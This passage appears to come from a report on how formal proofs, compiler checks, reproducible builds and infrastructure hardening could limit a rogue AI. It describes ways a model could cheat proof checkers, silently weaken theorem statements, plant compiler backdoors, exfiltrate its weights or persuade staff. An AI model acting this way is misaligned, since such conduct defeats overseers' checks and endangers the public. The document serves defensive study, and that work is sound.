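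The proofs needed little human attention. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of revision. Dalal notes that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

Some of the mistakes were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every account, there is a password that opens it" describes a normal system, but "There is a password that opens every account" describes a serious security flaw, and in Lean the two statements differ only in the order of two symbols. Claude also defined attackers that lacked some of the knowledge a real attacker would have by that stage, and a valid proof about such an attacker gives no assurance about a real one. Dalal advises people to write the definitions and statements by hand and let the model write only the proofs.

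Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) reports a similar experience with an older model. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, and the checker can't check whether definitions match the intended concepts. A few times, the model misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Undoing these errors took so long that the project was probably slower than doing it by hand. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a subtly wrong definition still produces no error message.

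Klaus and colleagues also had to design the specifications and find the loop invariants themselves. Models can suggest invariants without having to be trusted, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail and does no harm. They would have to be trusted to write specifications, because a proof may succeed even when the specification is wrong.

Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that human review need not grow with the amount of code, because for some kinds of task people can write one program that generates the specification for every case. For translating programs into another language, for example, the specification is always that the translation behaves like the original. Similarly, Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries all used one expectation, that the program shouldn't crash. The argument seems right for tasks where something already defines the correct answer. It doesn't help much with a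 policy engine, because somebody has to decide what an agent may do, and that decision differs between companies.

A model might also change a statement to make its job easier, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem. Dalal looked for such shortcuts and found none. When a faulty definition had made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version that the paper claimed. Neither model was trying to deceive anyone, so these cases are weak evidence about a rogue model, which would have good reason to leave a definition slightly too weak.

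The description of the machine can also be wrong, as Spectre and Rowhammer showed, and so can the translation of a program into Lean. Klaus and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean with tools that included one whose output is known to differ from real Rust in some cases, so they kept to simple functions where the translation is reliable. A hostile programmer could deliberately write code where the translation is unreliable.

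### Provers that attack the checker

Developers built proof assistants to catch honest mistakes by people who wanted a correct proof. A rogue model, or a model that training has rewarded only for getting proofs accepted, may look for any input that makes the tool report success. Some proof engineers therefore argue that interactive theorem proving isn't adversarially robust, meaning that it may not withstand somebody trying to cheat it. They point to several weaknesses:

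- A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it, and that code could interfere with the tool that reports the result.
- An author can redefine notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else.
- The proof assistant ACL2 lets authors switch off its protections for code they declare trustworthy. Somebody who does this can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3.
- Checkers have bugs. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, have recorded more than 80 ways of proving something false, most of them now fixed. One such bug is enough, because standard logic allows a proof of any statement from a contradiction, including a statement that a program is secure.

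Only the last weakness defeats the checker itself. The other three bypass it, and better procedures can block them. Lean's developers now recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes the theorem in a separate file, and Comparator compiles the model's work in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then checks that the proof is of the theorem the person wrote, uses only approved axioms and passes the check by Lean's kernel. Code hidden in the model's file cannot run in the process that decides whether to accept the proof.

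The argument is therefore right about how most people use proof assistants, but it doesn't show that proof is a weak defense against capable AI. To cheat a well-configured checker, a model has to find a logical flaw in a small program that specialists have studied for years, which is harder than persuading a human reviewer.

### Anthropic's search for logic bugs

Most software has no written specification, so its owners depend on audits. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) reported how well models can audit such code. A logic bug makes software break a rule it should follow, often without a crash or memory error. Fuzzing usually misses these bugs because it looks for crashes.

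*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test using 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, mostly in the database SQLite and an image library. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently. Each method had three attempts per bug.

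The researchers compared four methods. In code review, the model read the code, guessed where it might fail and tested its guesses. In informal proof, it tried to argue step by step that the code was correct and looked for a bug wherever the argument broke down. No checker verified these arguments. The other two methods paired the model with older tools, one with fuzzing and the other with symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for the ones that break a rule.

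| Method | Found from source code alone | Found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

A model that was told the rule the code should follow found nearly all the bugs, while one that had to infer the rule missed about half. Writing down what software should do is therefore valuable even if nobody proves that the code does it. Newer models do better without the rule: by code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. But Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that the set is small and that newer models remember some of the old bugs from training, which probably inflates their results.

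A model's report of a bug is easier to verify than its report that it found none, because anyone can run the input the model supplies and see whether the program misbehaves. A model that reports no bugs may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about one. Even Mythos 5.2 missed six of the 21 bugs, so a clean audit by a similar model is weak evidence of safety.

Shared blind spots help the defender in one way. If a rogue model has the same abilities as the auditor, it will tend to find flaws that the auditor has already found, and the owner can fix those first. The benefit disappears if the rogue model is somewhat better than the auditor or can make far more attempts to find flaws.

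### What models found in human-written defenses

The researchers also turned the methods on current software, including several non-learned defenses. One was Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. Its job is to make sure that the chip runs only approved firmware. The flaw let an attacker exploit the gap between two steps:

1. Caliptra reads the firmware and confirms that it is the approved version.
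2. Another component of the chip, which the attacker already controls, replaces the firmware.
3. The chip loads the replacement, which nobody has checked.

The cryptography works correctly throughout, and a memory-safe program could make the same mistake. The developers have fixed the bug. The general remedy is to copy the firmware into memory that no other component can change, then check and run that copy.

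*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers also found more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, a kind of proof checker that inspects small pieces of code before Linux lets them run inside its kernel. In one case the verifier treated a comparison of half of a memory address as if it covered the whole address, and so approved dangerous code. The researchers also found several dozen bugs in the Rust compiler. One of these, more than seven years old, let a five-line program read memory that it had already given up, which Rust promises can't happen in ordinary code.

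People wrote most of the code in these defenses before AI models could write much code, but human authorship doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The eBPF verifier has more than 20,000 lines and has grown with every new feature that Linux developers wanted to allow. A proof assistant's kernel can stay small because it checks finished proofs, while the verifier must determine whether a program is safe without being given a proof. This suggests keeping the trusted code small, whether people or AI models write it.

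Another case shows that models from different companies can find the same flaws. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server firmware is based. A wrong length calculation from April 2008 let an attacker on the same network overwrite a starting server's memory by sending it oversized error messages. A review system built on Google's Gemini flagged the flaw in May 2026. Google's engineers then exploited the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, which is supposed to block such systems, was on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in September from the source code alone.

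One shared discovery doesn't show that the two models share blind spots. But as with the cryptographic weaknesses, a rogue model of similar ability could probably have made the same discovery while servers were still exposed.

### A backdoor that no source review can find

Reviews and many proofs examine source code, but computers run the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker can exploit this difference:

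1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the login program, it also inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the result as everyone's compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code. The installed compiler still contains them, and it puts them into every new compiler that people build with it.

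Somebody could now read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. A rogue agent with access to a company's build system could plant a backdoor like this, and it would remain after the agent was gone. Trying to prove that the machine instructions are fully correct would expose the secret password, but proving only that the program never crashes would not, because the password doesn't cause a crash.

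David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, dates from 2005. It tests a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program has different machine instructions from the suspect, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Have the suspect compile the source code too, and compare the two results bit by bit.

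If the source code is clean and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the results are identical, because two programs built from the same source code should translate it in the same way. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap, only its result will include the hidden rules, so the files will differ. The unrelated compiler can have bugs, or even backdoors of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same trap. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation proved that the method works and applied it to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

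The method needs a compiler that can faithfully translate the suspect compiler's source code, and few languages have several good compilers. AI has made them easier to produce. In early 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. But a compiler written by Claude would be a poor test for a trap that a related model may have planted. An old compiler is better, since one archived in 2015 can't contain a trap from 2026. If it is too old to compile today's source code directly, engineers have to compile intermediate versions first.

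### Reproducible builds and independent checkers

Attackers can also tamper with a program after people have reviewed it. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had altered its product while the company's own systems were building it. The stored source code was clean and the company's signature was valid, so about 18,000 customers installed the altered version.

A reproducible build would have exposed the change. If the same source code always produces exactly the same file, several organizations can build the program separately and compare hashes. An attacker then has to compromise all of them in the same way. The comparison needs no AI and takes a fraction of a second.

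Making builds reproducible is tedious because ordinary builds include the time, folder names, and lists in whatever order the computer read them, and developers have to remove every such difference. Volunteers at Debian, a version of Linux, began serious work on this in 2013 and have made more than 90% of its packages reproducible in tests. Somebody also has to pay for the extra computers and investigate each mismatch, though most turn out to be harmless. If the organizations all use the same infected compiler, they will all produce the same infected file, so reproducible builds work best with diverse double-compiling. Another Linux project, GNU Guix, builds all its tools starting from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check by hand.

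Proofs can similarly be run through a second checker, and Lean already has alternatives to its official kernel written in other languages. But separately written programs can share failures, even when people write them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million tests. Different versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some cases were hard for everyone. Checkers written by one family of models would presumably share more failures. People working without a model should write at least one of the checkers, but such people will become harder to find as more programmers rely on AI.

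Compilers and checkers could all work perfectly and still approve a system whose specification is wrong. For a few critical components, such as the code that approves software updates, two teams could write the specification separately and have a model prove that the two versions are equivalent. Where the proof fails, either the teams disagree or one of them has made a mistake, and people can examine that point. Writing two specifications roughly doubles the most expensive human work, and it won't catch a case that both teams forgot.

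## How much critical infrastructure can be hardened, and how fast

Formally verified software and stronger ciphers protect critical infrastructure only after someone installs them in waterworks, power grids, hospitals, banks and telephone networks. The owners of these systems usually can't shut them down for long, and many have no staff who could do the work.

### Old equipment and many owners

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. About 50,000 of them serve the same community all year, and roughly nine in ten of those serve 10,000 people or fewer. Local governments own most of the large systems, but a small one may belong to a homeowners' association or a trailer park. Nearly 3,000 utilities, most of them municipal or cooperative, deliver electricity to customers.

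Office computers last three to five years and control equipment lasts 10 to 15, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Some equipment lasts much longer, and Hurst warns that a device bought today may still be running in 20 years. Many controllers now in service were therefore built before their makers expected anyone to attack them over a network.

Patching the computers that run critical infrastructure is hard. Some updates require a shutdown, and a nuclear reactor typically stops for refueling only every 18 to 24 months. The maker of an industrial controller may have gone out of business. A hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner's software. Telephone companies also run old equipment. Cisco found signs that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into US telecom companies, had used a router flaw that Cisco fixed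 in 2018.

Banks and government agencies still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that every vendor has its own version of COBOL and that the original programmers have often left. It also notes that organizations that must run without interruption can be very reluctant to install even critical security patches. Their reluctance is understandable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, including many in hospitals and banks.

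### The password was 1111

In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh. The controller regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. US agencies attributed the attack to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group was targeting controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, many of which were reachable from the internet and still had the factory password, 1111. An alarm alerted the staff in Aliquippa, who switched the controller off and ran the pumps by hand, and the water kept flowing. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices, including at least 34 at US water and wastewater sites.

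Changing the password and disconnecting the controller from the internet would have stopped the hackers at almost no cost. They needed almost no skill, and no proof or patch would have stopped them. Eight months earlier, the EPA had told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. It withdrew the instruction in October 2023, about six weeks before the attack, after three states and two industry groups sued. In 2024 the agency reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

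AI has since been used in attacks of this kind. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water infrastructure of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

In April 2026 Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that models are probably weakest at attacking industrial controllers, medical devices and regional banking software, because they saw little of that code in training. It also warned that an attacker who knows these systems could make up for this. Models have improved a lot since then, and the attackers at Aliquippa didn't need to understand the controller's code.

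### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw an identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 97,664 new entries in 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) puts the total at 100,000 later that month. Forecasters had expected far fewer as recently as that summer, when Help Net Security published *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

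AI is responsible for much of the growth in the CVE list, but not all. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists the clearing of old backlogs and closer scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined before. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, adds that more organizations can now issue CVE identifiers. So a doubling of the list doesn't mean software became twice as dangerous.

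Companies with large staffs have kept up better than most. On October 13 Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 flaws, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Kovacs 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Microsoft credits language models for the high number of discoveries (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Mozilla, with help from AI models, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois. But customers still have to test and install these updates, and Krebs notes that the large batches strain their security teams.

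Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic uses Claude to search such projects for flaws, and the public ledger that Anthropic (2026) keeps gives these figures for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to the projects | 5,087 |
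| Reports that the projects answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that the projects fixed | 629 |

The projects have fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong. It calls human review the slowest step and says it hasn't yet had the capacity to report many other confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while Claude's findings grew by almost 12,000. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts the entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a project has released a repair. Anthropic's number seems the fairer measure of repaired flaws, but it doesn't show how many users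 have installed the repairs.

If the projects made all 629 fixes in the seven months after Anthropic launched the program in April, they fixed about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take about four years. The real backlog is somewhat smaller because not every report deserves a fix. For example, VulnCheck found that the curl project, whose software transfers data for billions of devices, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The projects may also speed up. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scanner now sends proposed fixes with its reports, though somebody still has to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else.

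### Few flaws are ever exploited

In 2025 attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 newly published flaws, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop. The share was also about 1% for AI-discovered flaws in July 2026, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. Many flaws are useless to attackers because they are in features that nobody turns on, or because only someone already inside the system can reach them. Defenders would have a manageable number of flaws to fix if they could tell which 1% mattered.

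These shares may be too low because they count only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of OpenEMR, medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. Attackers exploited eight flaws in it, none of which was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

The first attacks came within a day of the flaws' publication. Attacks this fast are now common, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). By contrast, US reliability rules give operators of the main power grid 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. Since June 2026, US federal agencies have had to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Cornelißen, but that rule doesn't cover private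 companies or cities.

The share is also low partly because turning a flaw into a working attack has taken skilled people days or weeks. AI reduces that work. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. A rogue model could try flaws that human criminals ignore, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to what it would exploit.

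### Five remedies

Owners can combine five main remedies, which differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough.

| Remedy | Time needed | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Days for office software, months or years for control equipment | Staff time and shutdowns | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Isolating old equipment | Hours to months | New network hardware, lost remote access | Forgotten connections, USB drives |
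| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | Years | Translation and testing | Mistakes in the program's logic |
| Proving key components | Weeks for some recent proofs, years for adoption | Specifications and integration | Everything outside the proof |
| Manual fallback | Weeks, if hand controls still exist | Staff and training | Faster damage than people can react to |

Galois argues that defenders who rely on patching will lose, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to find them all. NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* describes a similar argument by two researchers, who want memory-safe languages, sandboxes and proofs built in from the start. Galois sells verification services, but the argument is sound for software that attackers can reach directly. It is less convincing as a plan for the next few years, because equipment already in the field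 needs protection before its software can be replaced.

Isolation suits that equipment best because it doesn't require changing the controller. A utility can disconnect a pump controller from the internet in an afternoon. If engineers need remote access, the utility can protect the controller with a small filtering device that passes only a short list of permitted commands. AI could write a filter for each new flaw within hours, and a person could check it if it is short. The filter also needs patches, so it should be much simpler than the controller it protects.

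### Rewriting old code

Errors in how C and C++ programs use memory account for about 70% of the serious security flaws in some large products. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents nearly all of these errors because its compiler rejects ordinary code that might cause them.

DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust), which began in 2024, aims to automate the translation and match the quality of a skilled Rust programmer's code. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose a $100 million organization that would use AI to secure 100 million lines of widely used open-source code by 2030. That is $1 a line, which is very little for critical software. Coding models have improved so much since then that translation may cost even less, and most of the money would probably go to testing the new versions and persuading people to use them.

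Google saved work on Android, its phone software, by writing most new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google explained that flaws are concentrated in recent code because people find and fix those in older code over time. This is less reassuring now that an AI model can search all the old code at once. Claude found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for decades.

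Better code helps only if people adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a formally verified version of the software that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people adopted it, partly because applications written for the standard library, OpenSSL, would need rewriting to use it. Proofs of open-source code benefit everyone, but the project's maintainers bear most of the cost. The paper suggests starting with small, widely used programs such as the database SQLite, which has 156,000 lines, and planning for adoption from the start. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) ranks proofs above memory-safe languages for assurance, but cautions that they are hard to apply to code that wasn't designed for them.

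### Working by hand

In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that let operators control substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterward.

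Operators can keep equipment running by hand through any software attack, provided the manual switches still exist and enough people know how to use them. Many owners have removed the switches and cut the trained staff to save money. Keeping both costs little compared with replacing a control system, but utilities have to pay for drills every year and see no benefit from them in a normal year. Manual control is too slow to stop a pressure surge or an overspeeding turbine, so those require mechanical trips. Crews also have to reach every site, and a rogue AI might attack hundreds of small utilities on the same day.

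### How long replacement takes

Suppose a utility has 1,000 controllers that each last 20 years, with ages spread evenly, and each costs $20,000. In a normal year it replaces the oldest 50, or 5%, for $1 million. If every new controller is secure, the share that is still old after t years is

1 − t / 20.

At 50 replacements a year, half of 1,000 controllers are still old after ten years. Doubling the rate to 100 a year cuts the time to replace them all from 20 years to ten, and the average time a controller stays in service unprotected from ten years to five.

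Doubling the replacement rate costs less than it seems. The utility spends $2 million a year for ten years, then can stop buying for the next ten because its oldest controller is only ten years old. It spends $20 million over 20 years either way, but doubling means spending it earlier, and borrowing the difference at 4% would cost about $4 million in simple interest. The harder problem is finding the extra $1 million a year and the crews to install twice as many devices.

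But if highly capable attackers arrive in three years, 85% of the controllers will still be old at the normal replacement rate, and 70% at double that rate. Changing the order of replacement helps more than doubling the rate. If 15% of the controllers could cause lasting damage, for example by wrecking a large transformer that takes two years or more to replace, the utility could replace those first and finish in three years on its normal budget. Nationally, the largest water systems could similarly be hardened first, since fewer than a tenth of US community water systems serve about four-fifths of the people who rely on one. The small systems would wait longest, so they need isolation and hand controls most.

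The model assumes that secure equipment is already for sale. If suppliers take three years to design and certify it, 65% of the controllers will still be old after ten years, instead of 50%.

### A measured case: new cryptography

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a useful test of how fast infrastructure can be hardened, because governments have planned it for years and the replacement algorithms already exist. A 2022 White House memorandum set a 2035 goal for US federal systems. The NSA required new equipment for national security systems to support the new algorithms from January 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to finish the most important work by January 1, 2031, according to Hurst, and everything by 2035. After the discovery of weaknesses in some current cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadlines up to the first half of 2027.

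Under the replacement model, 80% of today's equipment with a 20-year life will still be in place in 2030, and 55% in 2035, if owners replace it at the usual rate. Governments can therefore meet their deadlines for such equipment only if owners can update it in place or pay to replace it early.

Software that a few companies control can change much faster, as browsers did when they adopted ML-KEM. Chrome has set a March 2027 cutoff for certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Garrett (2026) calculates in *What do we do with keys?* that the authorities have only until about mid-December to prepare, because certificates they issue after that would still be in use at the cutoff.

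Hardware is harder to upgrade than software. Garrett notes that among the security chips that store computers' identity keys, most that are more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and the elliptic curve P-256. An owner who distrusts P-256 can switch to RSA, but the chip signs much more slowly with it. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip may still be safer than a stronger key on the computer's disk.

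Hurst cites the US government's own record as a warning. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to guard against forged answers. In 2008 the White House budget office gave federal agencies until December 2009 to sign their domains, and the agencies had guidance and a pilot project to practice on. Nearly seventeen years after the deadline, NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

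Agencies had little reason to hurry with DNSSEC, since a mistake can make a website unreachable and few users notice whether its domain name is signed. Browser and phone makers have stronger reasons to adopt the new cryptography, and they can push updates to all their users. A small water utility has similarly little reason to hurry, and it has less money than those agencies.

### What AI speeds up

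AI can already find flaws, draft repairs, translate code, write proofs and list which algorithms each system uses. It can also prepare much of the paperwork for certification. But it can't bring forward a reactor's next refueling, and it has little influence on when a city council votes on water rates.

Waiting for a planned shutdown can limit how much AI speeds up repairs. Suppose finding a flaw in a pump controller takes 30 days, the supplier needs 90 to repair and test it, the utility needs another 30 to try the update, and the next planned shutdown is 300 days after that, for a total of 450 days. If AI cuts the first three steps to 1, 30 and 15 days, the total falls only to 346, or 23% less. Meanwhile, the published repair gives attackers a good description of the flaw, which AI can also read.

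Buying a second controller would help far more than speeding up the repair. The utility could run one controller while updating the other instead of waiting for the shutdown, which would cut the 346 days to 46. Many large plants already have spares, but small utilities often can't afford them. Grants for spare controllers and shared technicians might protect small utilities sooner than better tools for finding flaws would.

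## How much of the defense these measures can carry

How much defenses that don't rely on AI models can contribute depends on how a rogue AI tries to do harm. Spare controllers would keep a small town's water running if the AI disabled the originals, but they wouldn't stop it from talking a bank employee into a transfer or ordering DNA from a careless supplier.

The table compares six routes, and its entries are rough judgments. A measure counts as blocking a route if greater skill doesn't help the attacker get past it, provided people installed it properly and its assumptions hold.

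| Route | What blocks it | What only slows or limits it | What does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Removing the connection; a proof, for the flaws it rules out | Patches, memory-safe languages | Fines on the AI, chip location checks |
| Stealing its own weights | Having no outgoing connection | A physical cap on outgoing data; encrypted weights, if the hardware keeps its keys secret | Proofs that programs don't crash |
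| Damaging physical plant | Mechanical trips and relief valves sized for the worst case; smaller stocks of dangerous material | Hand controls, which shorten the outage | Encryption, once the AI runs an operator's computer |
| Making pathogens | Nothing yet | DNA screening, supplier licenses, penalties for human helpers | Ciphers, chip location checks |
| Fraud and persuasion | Nothing in general | Call-backs, waiting periods, payment limits, several approvers | Ciphers and software proofs |
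| Misusing access that people gave it | Withholding the access | Spending limits, approvals, delays | Ciphers, signatures and air gaps, because the AI is already inside |

Most measures that block a route of attack take something away from the attacker, such as a cable, a tank of chlorine or a permission. That isn't possible when the AI needs the same thing to do its job.

### Why valid access and persuasion are hard to cover

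Most barriers that don't depend on AI models check whether a request comes from someone authorized to make it. A cipher requires a key, and an operating system checks permissions. If people give an AI agent the key, it passes the check whether or not its request is harmful.

A fixed rule can still limit the damage. For example, a company whose AI agent pays its suppliers might cap payments at $80,000 a day, the total of its bills on the busiest day. On a normal day, when the bills come to $60,000, a rogue agent could steal $20,000 and still pay every bill. Allowing payments only to accounts that a person has approved would prevent this, unless the agent tricked someone into approving a false supplier. Some harms can't be limited with a numerical cap. An agent that writes code can leave a subtle weakness in it without exceeding any permission.

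Persuasion creates the same problem through a person. The AI never touches the protected system, because the employee it has persuaded logs in with a real password and makes a request they are entitled to make. A barrier could screen the conversation earlier, but nobody has a rule that separates harmful sentences from harmless ones. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a chatbot's makers can't know whether a reader will post its answer, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A genuine photograph can also mislead people who see it out of context.

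Dickson criticizes mathematical guarantees for AI, but defenders of these guarantees accept this point. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) doesn't expect them to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open to formally specify what is safe.

### The case for a large share

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and a simple checker can verify a proof no matter who wrote it. They want to extend proofs from code to hardware and physical devices. Each dangerous device would contain a "provable contract", secure hardware that checks every action against a formal rule before allowing it.

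One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, the design program wouldn't produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless. The data center's chips wouldn't run an uncertified AI, the DNA machine wouldn't make the sequence, and the drones wouldn't take off. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

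Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard weapons and dangerous laboratories. They would therefore have hardware with fixed conditions control access, instead of a small group of people. The AI could then try to persuade whoever can change the conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest voting rules for such changes. Persuading hundreds of voters is presumably harder than persuading two guards.

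They go further and argue that nothing short of proof is safe. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation that fits certain assumptions, it can be proved from those assumptions. So if a computer can't be proved safe, it is unsafe in some situation that fits the assumptions, and a capable enough AI might find that situation.

The logic is sound, but it helps less in practice than it seems to. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof much shorter than a list of all those states. A system can therefore be safe without anyone ever finding the proof. The assumptions also include a description of the hardware, and Rowhammer showed that such descriptions can be wrong. Still, a failed attempt at a proof is a useful warning, as the bugs Claude found in open-source libraries showed.

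Under the 2023 proposal, developers would use neural networks to discover methods, have AI translate the methods into ordinary code that comes with a proof, and deploy that code instead of the networks. The large proof projects so far cover ordinary programs, not code extracted from a neural network. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro agreed that verifying today's large models directly probably isn't practical, and instead emphasized "gatekeepers" that stand between a model and its actions.

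### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general design for such gatekeepers. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

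For example, an AI might control the heater on a chemical tank. The specification requires the liquid to stay below 100 °C. The world model contains only two limits on warming, at most 3 degrees per minute of heating and at most 2 more after the heater goes off.

1. The liquid is at 94 °C, and the AI requests another minute of heat.
2. The verifier calculates the worst case, which is 97 °C after the minute and 99 °C if the heater then has to go off. It allows the request.
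3. The liquid is now at 96 °C, and the AI requests one more minute. The worst case is 99 °C and then 101 °C, so the verifier refuses.
4. A simple backup controller switches the heater off, and the liquid peaks at 98 °C or less.

Nobody has to trust or understand the AI, and the world model can be crude because it only has to bound the temperature, not predict it. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation. But the result doesn't hold if an attacker drains half the tank through another system, because the remaining liquid would then heat about twice as fast as the model allows.

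Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that passed the verifier stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, that is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which the heater completes in less than 17 hours. The real figure may be higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. It may be much lower against a rogue AI, which would look for the steps where the model is wrong.

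The design allows each part to be more or less rigorous. The weakest world models are trained simulators that nobody can inspect, and the strongest rest on proofs from the laws of physics. The strongest specification would cover everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behavior would be a human-level AI, so they suggest allowing for a range of things people might do. That works for a tank that an operator might refill at any time, but it doesn't solve the problem of persuasion. If the model allows a person to do almost anything after reading a message, the verifier would have to reject almost every message.

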